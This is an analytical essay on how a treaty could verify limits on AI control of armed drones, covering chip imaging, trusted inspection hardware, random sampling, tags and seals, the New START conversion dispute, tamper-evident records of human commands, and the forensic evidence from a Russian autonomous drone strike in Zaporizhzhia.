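Both experiments needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) instead used a modified electron microscope in an ordinary laboratory. They imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, down from about 240 hours with their previous detector. They first had to thin the chip until only six circuit layers remained.

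| X-ray image | Area | Resolution | Time taken | Time for 1 mm² at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 130 nm chip | 25 by 10 micrometres | 75–80 nm | 10 hours | 4.6 years |
| Synchrotron, uncut 16 nm chip | 40 micrometres across | 18.9 nm | 2 days | 4.4 years |
| Synchrotron, cut-out sample | Under 5 micrometres across | 4 nm | 40 hours | Over 230 years |

These times should fall. Fonseca and colleagues think they could have made a comparable image in under two hours. An upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron, due for completion in 2025, could in theory cut the time for the record image from 40 hours to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). A similar gain for the uncut chip would cut the time for a square millimetre to about 40 days. That would be fast enough to check one important chip, but hardly hundreds.

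*BeST* (2026), the newest result, describes an X-ray image of part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, a small self-contained computer from a family that many drone flight computers use. The image consists of cubes 8.8 nanometres wide, small enough to show individual parts of such a chip. The researchers again thinned the chip first and imaged only a small region.

Harack and colleagues are therefore right in practice about advanced chips, although physicists can now image any small region of an intact chip. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who include the team behind the Swiss record, say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection. They are also trying to reduce the X-ray dose because the radiation can damage the sample, which would be a problem if an inspected chip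 had to go back into a weapon.

### Equipment that has to satisfy both sides

Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s to see a test of nuclear weapon components. They could not examine the components, so their hosts showed them a green light on a radiation detector. Glaser, one of the physicists who proposed the zero-knowledge test for warheads, recalls in Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) that one of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Glaser agrees that an owner who builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green at will.

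The host has the opposite worry, that the equipment will record or transmit a secret. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) distinguishes two tasks. In certification, the host makes sure the equipment leaks nothing. In authentication, the inspector makes sure it measures what it is supposed to and has no hidden switch. An information barrier makes authentication harder, because the box that hides the readings from the inspector would also hide any rigging. The inspector would like to take the box home afterwards and open it, but the host won't release it once it has measured something secret. Kütt and Glaser say that thirty years of work had produced no system that satisfied both sides.

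Random selection solves part of the problem. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The host can let those nine go because they have never been exposed to secret information, and it keeps the tenth. If the host rigged one box, the inspector has a one in ten chance of using it for the measurement and a nine in ten chance of finding it. If the host rigged two or more, at least one will always be among the nine. The method fails if dismantling a box does not reveal the rigging, which could well happen if the box contains a modern processor.

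Cankaya's design for data centres avoids shared chips. Each side distrusts any chip it did not make itself, even after inspecting it, and relies on several simple processors from different suppliers that check one another's results. An inspection box could likewise use one processor from each side and show a green light only when both agree, so the host could not produce a green light alone. The host would have to keep or destroy the inspector's processor after the test, and the inspector could still cause a false red light.

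### Why a forty-year-old computer might be easier to trust

Kütt and Glaser built an inspection device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and drawn its complete circuit, and others have built a working copy from separate transistors.

The device counts gamma rays in twelve energy bands and compares the counts with those from a trusted reference object. If the reference gives Tᵢ counts in band i and the object under test gives Mᵢ, the device computes

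χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ,

where Σ means adding up the results for all twelve bands. A band with 400 counts in the reference and 440 in the test object adds 40² ÷ 400 = 4. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100. They used radioactive cobalt as the reference and added a little caesium to make a false object. In 150 measurements of each, the totals for the two were clearly different. An inspection would take two to three minutes.

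They give two reasons for trusting such old parts. A processor this slow has little capacity to spare for a hidden function, and it is implausible that a chip designer in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device nobody had yet imagined.

The second reason applies only to a chip that really is old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so the inspector would have to rule out a recent imitation. Kütt and Glaser proposed doing this with X-ray microscopes or by establishing the chip's age, but had not yet tried either. X-rays look promising because the 6502 dates from a time when chip features measured about 8 micrometres, and Fonseca and colleagues report that commercial X-ray machines typically resolve between 0.3 and 1 micrometre. The device also has other parts, including a ready-made high-voltage supply and a chip that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. It also has to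 store the reference counts, which would be secret for a real warhead.

It is also hard to keep these devices simple. Glaser complains that people add features until nobody fully understands the devices, and Princeton University cites the British and Norwegian information barrier as an example.

### A chip for the release controller

The example drone's release controller is easier to inspect than a warhead detector because it never handles secret information. The owner can therefore let an inspector take the chip away and photograph every transistor, while the AI module uses the newest and most secret processor available.

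Could a 6502 do the work? A common kind of digital signature is a number 256 bytes long. Checking it in the simplest way takes about 262,000 multiplications of one byte by another. The 6502 has no instruction for multiplying, so each would take around 70 steps, and the whole check would take

262,000 × 70 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 18 seconds

at a million steps a second. That is far too slow if release messages expire after two seconds. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would travel 900 metres while the controller worked. The British and Norwegian device used a more recent 8-bit microcontroller, which runs at 16 million steps a second and can multiply directly. It could check the signature in a fraction of a second. The parties could have a chip of that sort made at 90 nanometres or coarser, where the searchers in the microscope trial found every change.

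Making the controller chip jointly would give both sides more confidence in it. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties may have to design and build verification hardware together. Their main worry is the secrecy of leading factories, which matters much less for a production process that is decades old. The parties could publish the controller's design, place observers from both sides in the factory and keep the finished chips under joint guard until a technician installs them. The weapon's owner would then fear that its rival had secretly added a circuit for switching the weapon off, so each side should be able to pick chips at random and take them apart.

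If the factory makes 500 chips, 100 of them bad, and the Verifier destroys 20 to inspect them, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 1%. If only five of the 500 are bad, the chance is 81%. Random inspection can therefore restrain a cheat who needs many altered chips, but not one who needs a single chip, as Harack and colleagues also note. A single bad chip could expose a whole data centre's secrets, whereas on the drone it would give the owner one illicit weapon, which may not matter much by Nitze's standard. Inspecting 20 chips at two days each would occupy one microscope for 40 days.

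The owner would have to pay for the destroyed chips and add a circuit board to every drone, but would lose almost no performance. Harack and colleagues expect chips that inspectors can check to be slower than others, especially for AI, but this design doesn't require checking the AI's chip. If the bound were on the model's behaviour instead, inspectors would have to check the AI module's processor, which nobody can do yet. Remote attestation would also be difficult, because it needs a chip that can keep a key secret from its owner, and a simple old chip is poorly suited to that.

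Even if the controller is trustworthy, the bomb might have another trigger. Harack and colleagues point out that as electronics shrink, it becomes harder to show that none are present, and a chip small enough to fit inside a connector could bypass the controller. The search is easier if the parts next to the bomb contain no electronics. The release mechanism could be just a coil, a latch and two wires from the controller, which an inspector could check with an ordinary X-ray machine.

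## From one inspected device to a whole fleet

Suppose that inspectors have taken one example drone apart and are satisfied that its AI cannot release the bomb. The owner may have a thousand others. The bound holds across the fleet only if three further claims are true:

- Every drone that the owner has declared matches the inspected one.
- The owner has no undeclared drones.
- Nobody alters a drone after its inspection.

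Two devices need to match only in the parts that enforce the bound. If the bound is that the AI has no access to the release circuit, two drones must have the same release controller and surrounding wiring, but they can have different cameras, engines and AI models. This helps because nobody can yet show that two advanced chips are identical.

### How many drones to inspect

Inspectors cannot open every drone, so they pick some at random. Let N be the number of declared drones, m the number that break the bound, and n the number that the inspectors open. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n drones out of N, and C(N − m, n) is the number of those choices that miss every bad drone. The chance of finding at least one is

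1 − C(N − m, n) ÷ C(N, n).

In a squadron of ten drones with two bad ones, an inspector who picks three has 120 possible choices, and 56 of them miss both bad drones. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The same formula gives these figures for larger fleets:

| Drones in the fleet | Bad drones | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
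| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | About 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | About 58,000 |

The parties therefore have to decide how many illicit drones would matter. Even one would be too many if it carried a nuclear bomb. But a single large drone with ordinary bombs would rarely change the course of a war, so for such drones a threshold of 50 in 1,000 reflects the military risk better than one in 1,000.

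Ukraine and Russia now build small drones by the million. A few hundred with a hidden ability to attack on their own would make little difference to armies that use thousands a week. Tens of thousands would matter, and about 60 inspections would probably reveal them. Inspectors can therefore use sampling even for fleets this large, provided they have a complete list to sample from.

The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognises a bad drone. If inspectors recognise only half of the bad drones they examine, the 57 inspections have about a 77% chance of finding at least one, not 95%.

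Choosing the drones badly is a bigger problem. Suppose the 1,000 drones are spread evenly over 20 bases and the owner keeps all 50 bad ones at one base. Inspectors who visit three bases and open 19 drones at each have also made 57 inspections, but they have only a 15% chance of visiting the right base. They should pick from the whole fleet and make the owner produce those particular drones, which requires a way to tell the drones apart.

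### Tags and seals

A tag identifies one object and should be hard to copy or move to another object. Serial numbers are easy to copy, so engineers at Sandia developed an arms control tag made of reflective specks in clear plastic. Inspectors photograph it under lights from several directions. A forger would have to reproduce the position and angle of a great many specks.

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, relied on simpler tags. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each side told the other when a new missile left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The two countries exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) describes how hosts at a missile base gave inspectors a list of the missiles there and the number of warheads on each,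 and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts therefore had to commit to the list before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose.

On the example drone, the tag belongs on the release controller, because mechanics replace wings and engines. A seal could cover the controller, its wires to the bomb and every port a technician could use to load software. On later visits, inspectors could compare photographs of the tag and seal in a few minutes and open only a handful of drones.

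Seals also break for innocent reasons. A mechanic who repairs a damaged drone near the front may have to break its seal, so a broken seal should lead to a full inspection before anyone makes an accusation. Drones that destroy themselves are a worse problem, because their tags are destroyed too. If an owner reports that it used up 300 loitering munitions in a month, the Verifier cannot tell whether it used 270 and hid 30.

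### Drones that are not on the list

If every armed drone must have a tag, an untagged one is a violation whatever its AI can do, so a Verifier who finds the wreck of one doesn't need to examine its circuits. Suppose that each hidden drone has a 1% chance a year of being discovered through a crash, a photograph or a mechanic who talks. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one of 300 hidden drones within the year is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If all 300 sit in one locked warehouse and never fly, the discoveries are not independent, and the chance could be close to 1%.

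Baker found that the original system for checking that states were not building nuclear weapons concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, which also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies about suspect sites. Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but only a few known attempts at serious cheating have tested them.

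Large drones could reasonably be treated the same way. Like heavy bombers, they need runways, hangars and crews who practise, and the Deep Cuts Commission thinks that satellites and other national means let the United States and Russia count each other's heavy bombers with high confidence. A small drone fits in a crate, and the workshop that makes it looks like any other electronics workshop, so an inspection system is unlikely to establish that a country has no undeclared small drones.

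### The converted bombers and launch tubes

New START limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers. A bomber or a submarine's launch tube stopped counting toward that limit once its owner converted it so that it could not deliver nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for the drone owner's claim, because a converted bomber still flies and drops bombs but is supposed to have lost one function.

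The United States converted four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all. The navy reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut. The Air Force says it converted about 30 B-52H bombers, while Russia counts 41. According to a 2018 Russian letter in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians removed a connection box and the switch that enables nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to block the switch, removed cable connectors and capped the wires.

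Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that Russia "cannot verify that this reequipment is irreversible". He said that the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads back on the converted systems, Interfax (2018) reported. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) put the number of wrongly excluded systems at more than 100, a figure that seems to include four silos used for training.

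The United States answered that the treaty did not require a conversion to be permanent. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), the converted items could not employ nuclear weapons, American officials had shown them to Russia, and Russian inspectors could return to check.

Both sides had a point. The treaty did not require permanence, but the other party had to be able to confirm the result. A missing box is weak evidence of a lost function when the owner can put the box back. The American position made sense only while inspections continued, and they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

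The two sides came closer to a settlement on the tubes than on the bombers. TASS reported during the pandemic that Ryabkov had confirmed "some progress" on the tubes, and by March 2023 the State Department said the two sides had reached an understanding on additional voluntary measures. The Deep Cuts Commission wrote in December 2023 that talks about the bombers had not yet resumed. The extra measures for the tubes were probably never used. Russia had not announced an inspection visit since February 2020, and in June 2023 the United States began refusing visas to Russian inspectors, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) still accused the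 United States of a material breach but did not mention the conversions.

Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, who called Russia's suspension of the treaty a political decision that followed from bad relations, so the treaty's collapse shouldn't be blamed on a few capped wires. Russia could also accept evidence when it wanted to. Interfax's *Russia assumes U.S. didn't breach New START by stealthily deploying launchers* reports that in January 2021 Ryabkov told the Russian parliament that Moscow assumed the United States had not secretly deployed launchers, and that he cited the 18 inspections a year. Russia therefore accepted the evidence about how many launchers existed while it was still disputing the evidence that some of them had lost a function. The drone's owner needs to prove that a function is missing, which is harder than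 proving a count.

### How fast an owner can undo a limit

The bombers also provide a rare public estimate of the cost of reversing a hardware limit. Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, reports that the US Air Force expected to spend about $4.5 million, or $150,000 per aircraft, to restore the nuclear role to some 30 bombers. An official called the work "relatively easy". It was to begin within a month of the treaty's limits lifting and finish by 2029. That schedule is slow, probably because the Air Force hoped to do the work during planned maintenance, and the work could presumably go faster in a crisis. A former B-52 pilot quoted by TWZ thought the necessary wiring was probably still in place.

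The submarine tubes seem to have stayed shut longer than the treaty required. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted 20 working tubes per submarine in October 2026, eight months after the treaty expired.

For the example drone, the time depends on what the owner has to change. The figures below are rough guesses for 500 drones and ten technicians who work around the clock:

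| How the limit works | What the owner has to do | Time for 500 drones |
|---|---|---|
| A program in rewritable memory | Load another program, 5 minutes each | About 4 hours |
| A program in read-only memory | Replace a chip, 20 minutes each | About 17 hours |
| No wire from the AI to the release circuit | Open the drone and fit a cable, 2 hours each | About 4 days |
| A controller set in resin, with all spare boards under joint guard | Design and make a new controller, then fit it | Months |

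An owner can undo even a hardware limit in days if the cable is already in a storeroom and the connector is already on the circuit board. The B-52 conversions had this weakness. A treaty on drones could avoid it by requiring the owner to leave out the connector and by keeping track of spare parts, though this would slow the owner's repairs.

Reversal time determines whether inspectors can catch a conversion partway through. Suppose they visit every 30 days and open ten of the 500 drones at random. If the owner needs 60 days to convert the fleet and starts just after a visit, half the drones will be converted by the next one. The chance that none of the ten drones they open has been converted is then (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. But if converting the fleet takes only four hours, the owner can start the evening before an attack, and no schedule of visits will catch the conversion in time.

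### Nitze's standard and a weaker one

Nitze's standard, that verifiers must catch a serious violation early enough to deny its benefit, amounts to a rule about time:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off.

If the inspectors need 30 days to notice that the drones are being converted and the rival needs another 20 to prepare its defences, a conversion that takes 60 days meets the standard, but one that takes four hours does not. The rival could respond faster by keeping its own forbidden program ready to load, but then either side could abandon the rule overnight.

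The standard tolerates small violations, and governments have applied it that way. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, the US State Department had high confidence in January 2025 that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year.

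Mittelsteadt adds a weaker aim, discouragement. Even a method that fails Nitze's test can reduce cheating if the owner cannot be sure of escaping discovery. Suppose that successful cheating is worth G to the owner, that discovery costs it L, and that the chance of discovery is p. Cheating does not pay if

p > G ÷ (G + L).

If being caught would hurt a cheater four times as much as success would help, a 20% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. In the fleet of 1,000 with 50 bad drones, five inspections give about a 23% chance of finding one, while a 95% chance takes 57 inspections. New START's inspections worked on this principle. Inspectors could check only one missile per visit, but the Deep Cuts Commission says both sides thought the risk of discovery would deter cheating. If 50 of 500 missiles had been overloaded, ten random checks in a year would have had about a 65% chance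 of finding at least one.

But deterrence also depends on what happens after cheating is discovered. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states, in which a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. So if one side cheats, its rival's drones will probably start attacking on their own too. That prospect may restrain a government in peacetime, but it is a much weaker deterrent to one that has already decided to go to war and expects its first strike to succeed.

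A ban on AI access to the release circuit could meet Nitze's standard for large drones, if the limit is in the hardware, takes months to undo and comes with tags, random checks and visits to suspect sites. If the limit is only in software, the parties can at most hope to deter cheating in peacetime. Rules about how a model behaves meet neither standard, because nobody can yet prove compliance even for one drone. Limits on the AI in small drones do little better, since the owner can easily hide the drones and can fit a $100 guidance module to any of them. Sampling may still deter an owner from converting the small drones on its list, but the owner can build others without listing them.

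## Checking after use that a human was in control

If an owner can convert a fleet in four hours, a Verifier may learn more from what the drones did than from what they could have done. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) thought it virtually impossible to show that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode, so they proposed checking that a person had commanded each attack. The owner of the example drone would then have to prove that the AI did not release the bomb, instead of proving that it cannot.

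Their scheme has six steps:

1. The operator's console records the pictures and data on the screen, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could come from physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. When the operator orders a release, a "glass box" at the console computes a fingerprint of the record up to that moment and adds the time. Unlike the contents of a black box, its hardware and software are public.
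3. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the release, notes the time and computes a fingerprint of the drone's own data.
4. Straight after the release, the console's box sends its fingerprint and time to the drone's box over the radio link.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit from time to time, confirm that the boxes work and download the fingerprints. The full records stay with the owner.
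6. Later, the treaty body asks for the records of particular attacks and checks them against the fingerprints it holds.

In the original version, the treaty body could ask for a record only when it had evidence of an illegal attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added a possible quota of random checks. Altmann now expects a delay of months between attack and disclosure, though probably not much more than a year. He also expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

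### One attack, second by second

Suppose that the example drone bombs a truck:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:03:05.0 | The operator marks the truck on the screen. |
| 14:03:20.0 | The operator presses the release switch, and the console's box notes the time. |
| 14:03:20.6 | The release circuit closes, and the drone's box notes the time. |
| 14:03:22.0 | The console's fingerprint reaches the drone's box. |

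Everything here is consistent with a human command. Other patterns would need explaining:

| What the inspectors find | Innocent explanation | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| The command has a later time than the release. | The clocks disagree. | The AI released the bomb, and someone pressed the switch afterwards. |
| The drone's box shows a release but holds no fingerprint from a console. | Jamming cut the link just after the command. | No console ordered the release. |
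| The console's box shows a command, but the drone's box shows no release. | The bomb stuck. | Someone disabled the box on the drone. |
| The disclosed record does not match its fingerprint. | The file is damaged. | The owner edited the record. |

Inspectors can often tell the two explanations apart by checking the console's box. If jamming cut the link after a genuine command, that box will still have a record of the command at 14:03:20.0.

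Checking whether the command came before the release requires accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts in a million, or 1.7 seconds a day, which is nearly three times the gap between command and release in this example, so the boxes would have to synchronise their clocks before every flight. If the drone has a separate release controller, its box could also store the signed message that the controller accepted. That would link the release to one command even if the clocks were wrong.

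### What a matching record leaves open

A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the box computed its fingerprint. The console's fingerprint in the drone's box also shows that the console and the drone were in contact around the time of the release. This evidence is useful but falls well short of proving that a person made every decision to attack.

The owner might not have recorded every attack. A drone that the owner never registered has no glass box, and an enemy may shoot down a registered one before anyone downloads its data. The best check is for people who were bombed to report the time of the attack, so that the treaty body can look for a matching entry.

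How well that works depends on how often the owner attacks. If the owner makes 500 recorded attacks a day, spread evenly, about 70% of any unrecorded attacks will happen within a minute of a recorded one. If witnesses can use a camera with an accurate clock to time an attack to within five seconds, only about 6% will fall that close to a recorded one. The owner could still offer the wrong record as cover, but disclosing that record would show a different target.

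The person in the video may not have made the decision either. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. Someone could leave an identity key in the console all day while a program sends the commands.

The video of the operator's hands is weaker evidence than it was in 2013. A fingerprint cannot show that the original file was genuine. Even in 2013, an owner could have filmed a hand pressing a switch and replayed the video, since one press looks much like another. AI can now generate a different pair of hands for every attack, with the right screen reflected in the operator's glasses. If the camera were part of the glass box and signed each picture as it took it, nobody could substitute a file later, but the owner could still put a display in front of the lens.

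The treaty body could make this kind of fraud riskier by interviewing some of the operators named in the records. An owner that had replaced 200 operators with a program would need 200 people who could describe attacks they had never carried out and keep their accounts consistent. Such testimony would be harder to fake than a video, though a state that can threaten the witnesses would find it easier.

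An honest record contains evidence about the quality of the decision, which an inspection of the release circuit cannot provide. The record can show whether the operator studied the truck for 15 seconds or approved 40 targets in ten minutes, and whether the AI had already drawn a box around the truck.

In Gubrud and Altmann's view, a commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, automatic target recognition or preprocessed data. A drone whose AI picks out objects for the operator could stay within the limit on the AI's control and still fail to meet that standard.

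### Storage, secrecy and delay

iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page brief by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, discusses challenges and possible solutions without proposing a verification system. Harack and colleagues refer to it on the technical and operational difficulty of demonstrating human control, and for further concerns about schemes of this kind. They raise three objections themselves, about storage, secrecy and delay.

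They doubt that a device could hold all the data, especially one that operates alone for months or years. For the example drone, this is not a serious problem. Three video streams at 5 million bits a second, kept for two minutes around each attack, take up 225 million bytes. A memory card of a trillion bytes would hold recordings of more than 4,000 attacks. Storage becomes a problem only if the parties want a record of the whole mission. One stream would fill about 1.6 trillion bytes in a month and 20 trillion in a year.

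Some versions of the scheme keep the data in military facilities instead, which leaves doubt about whether they are what the machine recorded. Harack and colleagues reply that only the fingerprints need protection. The owner can keep the full records on ordinary equipment, because any data it later produces must match the fingerprints. This addresses later editing, but false data that entered the system before the box computed their fingerprint would also match.

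Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because anyone who reviews an attack will learn things about the owner's operations, personnel and equipment that have nothing to do with the bound. Harack and colleagues would ideally have a computer examine the records and report only whether the attack followed the rules, but they expect this to be extremely difficult because somebody would have to turn legal requirements into a program.

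The problem is smaller for the drone's bound, because a program can easily check whether a signed command from a registered console came before the release. The program could run in the kind of neutral facility that might check a secret design. But if the parties also want to know whether the operator exercised judgement, a person will probably have to watch the video.

A rival who receives a fingerprint for every attack can still count the attacks, and a steady stream of fingerprints from every device would reveal the size of the fleet. To avoid this, Harack and colleagues suggest sending the fingerprints in daily or weekly bundles, or combining them in a structure called a Merkle tree.

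Suppose the owner has four records, A, B, C and D. The owner adds a long random number to each record and computes a fingerprint of the result. It then computes one fingerprint from the fingerprints of A and B, another from those of C and D, and a final one, called the root, from these two. The treaty body receives only the root. To disclose B later, the owner hands over B with its random number, the fingerprint of A, and the combined fingerprint of C and D. The treaty body can then recompute the root and confirm that B was included from the start, without learning anything about the contents of the other three records.

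A larger tree could have one place for every minute of the day, with random numbers in the minutes when nothing happened. The treaty body would then receive one root a day whether the owner had made 500 attacks or none. If a bomb fell at 14:03, the treaty body would ask the owner to reveal the entry for that minute, which takes only 11 extra fingerprints in a tree with 2,048 places. If the entry held only a random number, the owner would find it hard to explain why the attack was missing.

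But bundling has drawbacks. If the owner made ten attacks in a day, more than 99% of the minutes would be empty, so random checks would mostly find nothing. A daily bundle would also give a forger up to a day to prepare a false record, unless the glass box itself fixed each fingerprint at the time and built the tree.

Delay protects the owner's secrets but makes the evidence less useful. Harack and colleagues point out that other states might trust a system much less if it lets the owner delay its proof. By Nitze's standard, a disclosure a year after the attack is far too late to deny a cheater the benefit of cheating. A late disclosure could still deter some misuse or help to establish a norm, and fingerprints sent promptly would prevent the owner from rewriting the record in the meantime.

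The owner might also claim to have lost a record. A fingerprint cannot restore the file, so the treaty would need a rule for missing records. If losses had no consequences, a cheating state could claim to have lost any incriminating record, but treating every loss as a violation would penalize an honest state whose command post had burned down. A sensible compromise would be to tolerate a small percentage of losses and require copies in at least two places.

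### Weapons that destroy themselves

A loitering munition destroys its glass box when it hits the target, so Altmann would have the munition send its data to the control station before the attack. The station would store the data and compute both fingerprints.

Having two boxes loses much of its value when the weapon is a munition. On the example drone, an independent device detects the release, and inspectors can find that device on the aircraft afterwards. With a munition, both records are in the owner's control station, and the Verifier has no surviving object to compare them with.

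The record also stops when the link does. With the guidance modules used in Ukraine, it can miss the last 500 metres of the flight, when the AI is in control. At 25 metres a second, that is 20 seconds. The record could show that an operator chose a vehicle, but not that the munition hit that vehicle rather than the one next to it.

Altmann acknowledges that somebody still has to devise rules for such weapons and that researchers need to study cheating systematically. The gap is large because many of the small drones that Russia and Ukraine build by the million are designed to explode on impact.

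### Evidence from behaviour and wreckage

Kallenborn proposes an alternative that does not depend on the owner's records. States and investigators would watch how drones behave in combat, collect the ones that crash, and punish violations. He thinks this might deter the worst uses of autonomous weapons, but doesn't expect it to prevent all use of them.

Altmann lists reaction speed as one sign that a weapon attacked without human control. Suppose that a picture takes half a second to reach the operator, the operator needs a second to recognise a vehicle and press the switch, and the command takes half a second to return. A drone that attacks 0.3 seconds after a vehicle leaves a garage cannot have waited for that operator to respond to the vehicle. But an observer would have to know when the drone first saw the vehicle, and the operator might have ordered an attack on the garage door in advance.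 A cheating owner could also program the drone to wait two seconds. This would make the drone slower, and Altmann considers speed the strongest military reason for autonomy, but the drone could still attack when its communications were jammed.

The number of drones is another sign, because one person cannot direct hundreds of them individually. Altmann suggests looking for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Neither Kallenborn nor Altmann gives a maximum number of drones per operator. If it were five, an attack by 300 drones would need 60 operators, which a large army can easily supply and an observer cannot count. Kallenborn adds that drones following a programmed satellite-navigation route can also look like a swarm, so a better sign is that they change their behaviour when something unexpected happens.

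Some drones may carry visible marks of autonomy. Adevărul's *Dronele rusești, echipate cu procesoare americane Nvidia* reports a preliminary analysis of a new version of the Russian Lancet, which had coloured circles like those on the autonomous V2U. The circles may help drones keep formation in a swarm. They are a lead for investigators, but an owner could paint them on any drone as a decoy.

Wreckage can provide stronger evidence, because investigators can recover flight logs, pictures and video from it and trace components to their makers. Kallenborn considers a drone's apparent inability to receive remote commands strong evidence that it operated autonomously. This is reasonable, but Gubrud had already noted that a link to an operator does not show that a weapon cannot act alone. The V2U, for instance, has both a two-way mobile-network link and an AI module that recognises objects and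 guides it to a target, according to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* (2026).

The most detailed public case so far is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays a New York Times investigation, which found that operators had sent the drone towards the station but that its software selected the final target. The software was reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and did not reach the tanks.

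Investigators had several kinds of evidence:

- Drones of this type had no antennas for remote control.
- About half a dozen aircraft flew together in the attack, and none emitted radio signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.
- The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain and code that specified which kinds of object to attack.

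The computer alone would prove little, because Jetson chips are also found in Russian Zala reconnaissance drones, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská rozvědka* (2026). Radio silence is ambiguous because a drone may receive commands without transmitting, or use a fibre-optic cable, though the cable would probably leave a spool in the wreckage. The missing antennas and the readable code are much stronger evidence together. They are also consistent with the investigators' finding, reported in Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*, that earlier AI-guided drones generally needed a pilot to confirm the target, while those tested between May and July did not.

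Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products, but that does not establish what the code did. A treaty body would want to examine the boards itself and know who had handled them. Investigators were also lucky that the memory was readable. Kallenborn warns that advanced military drones may have strong encryption or destroy themselves, and Russia could encrypt the next version.

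Even with the code, people could disagree about whether a human was in control. The operators picked the petrol station, and the software picked the point to hit. A defender of the weapon could compare this to a missile that homes in on the hottest part of a ship. But once the drone was choosing among objects at the station, the operators' judgement did not protect the people there. A treaty that required a human to select each target would have to specify how precise that selection must be.

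Findings also go out of date. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes researchers who dismantle recovered weapons to work out what each part does. They estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify a drone again after two or three. When the newspaper visited, they were still investigating a magnetic sensor found a week or two earlier. Proof that a drone from May had no autonomous mode would therefore be weak evidence about one built in September.

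Wreckage has an advantage over a planned inspection because the owner cannot choose which drone the enemy shoots down or prepare it for examination. If the example drone's release controller survived a crash, the other side could compare its program with the approved fingerprint. A mismatch would expose the owner, but the check covers only that drone, so a match would not show that the others were unaltered.

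### "Did not" instead of "cannot"

Gubrud accepts that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons directly. He would still declare the ban, but verify it through a requirement to keep a person in control of each use of force. This approach has merit, since a drone that could attack on its own but never does leaves the decision to people. Gubrud and Altmann also note that states regularly respect some rules of war, such as the ban on blinding lasers, without any verification. A record that might expose a violation would be better than no verification.

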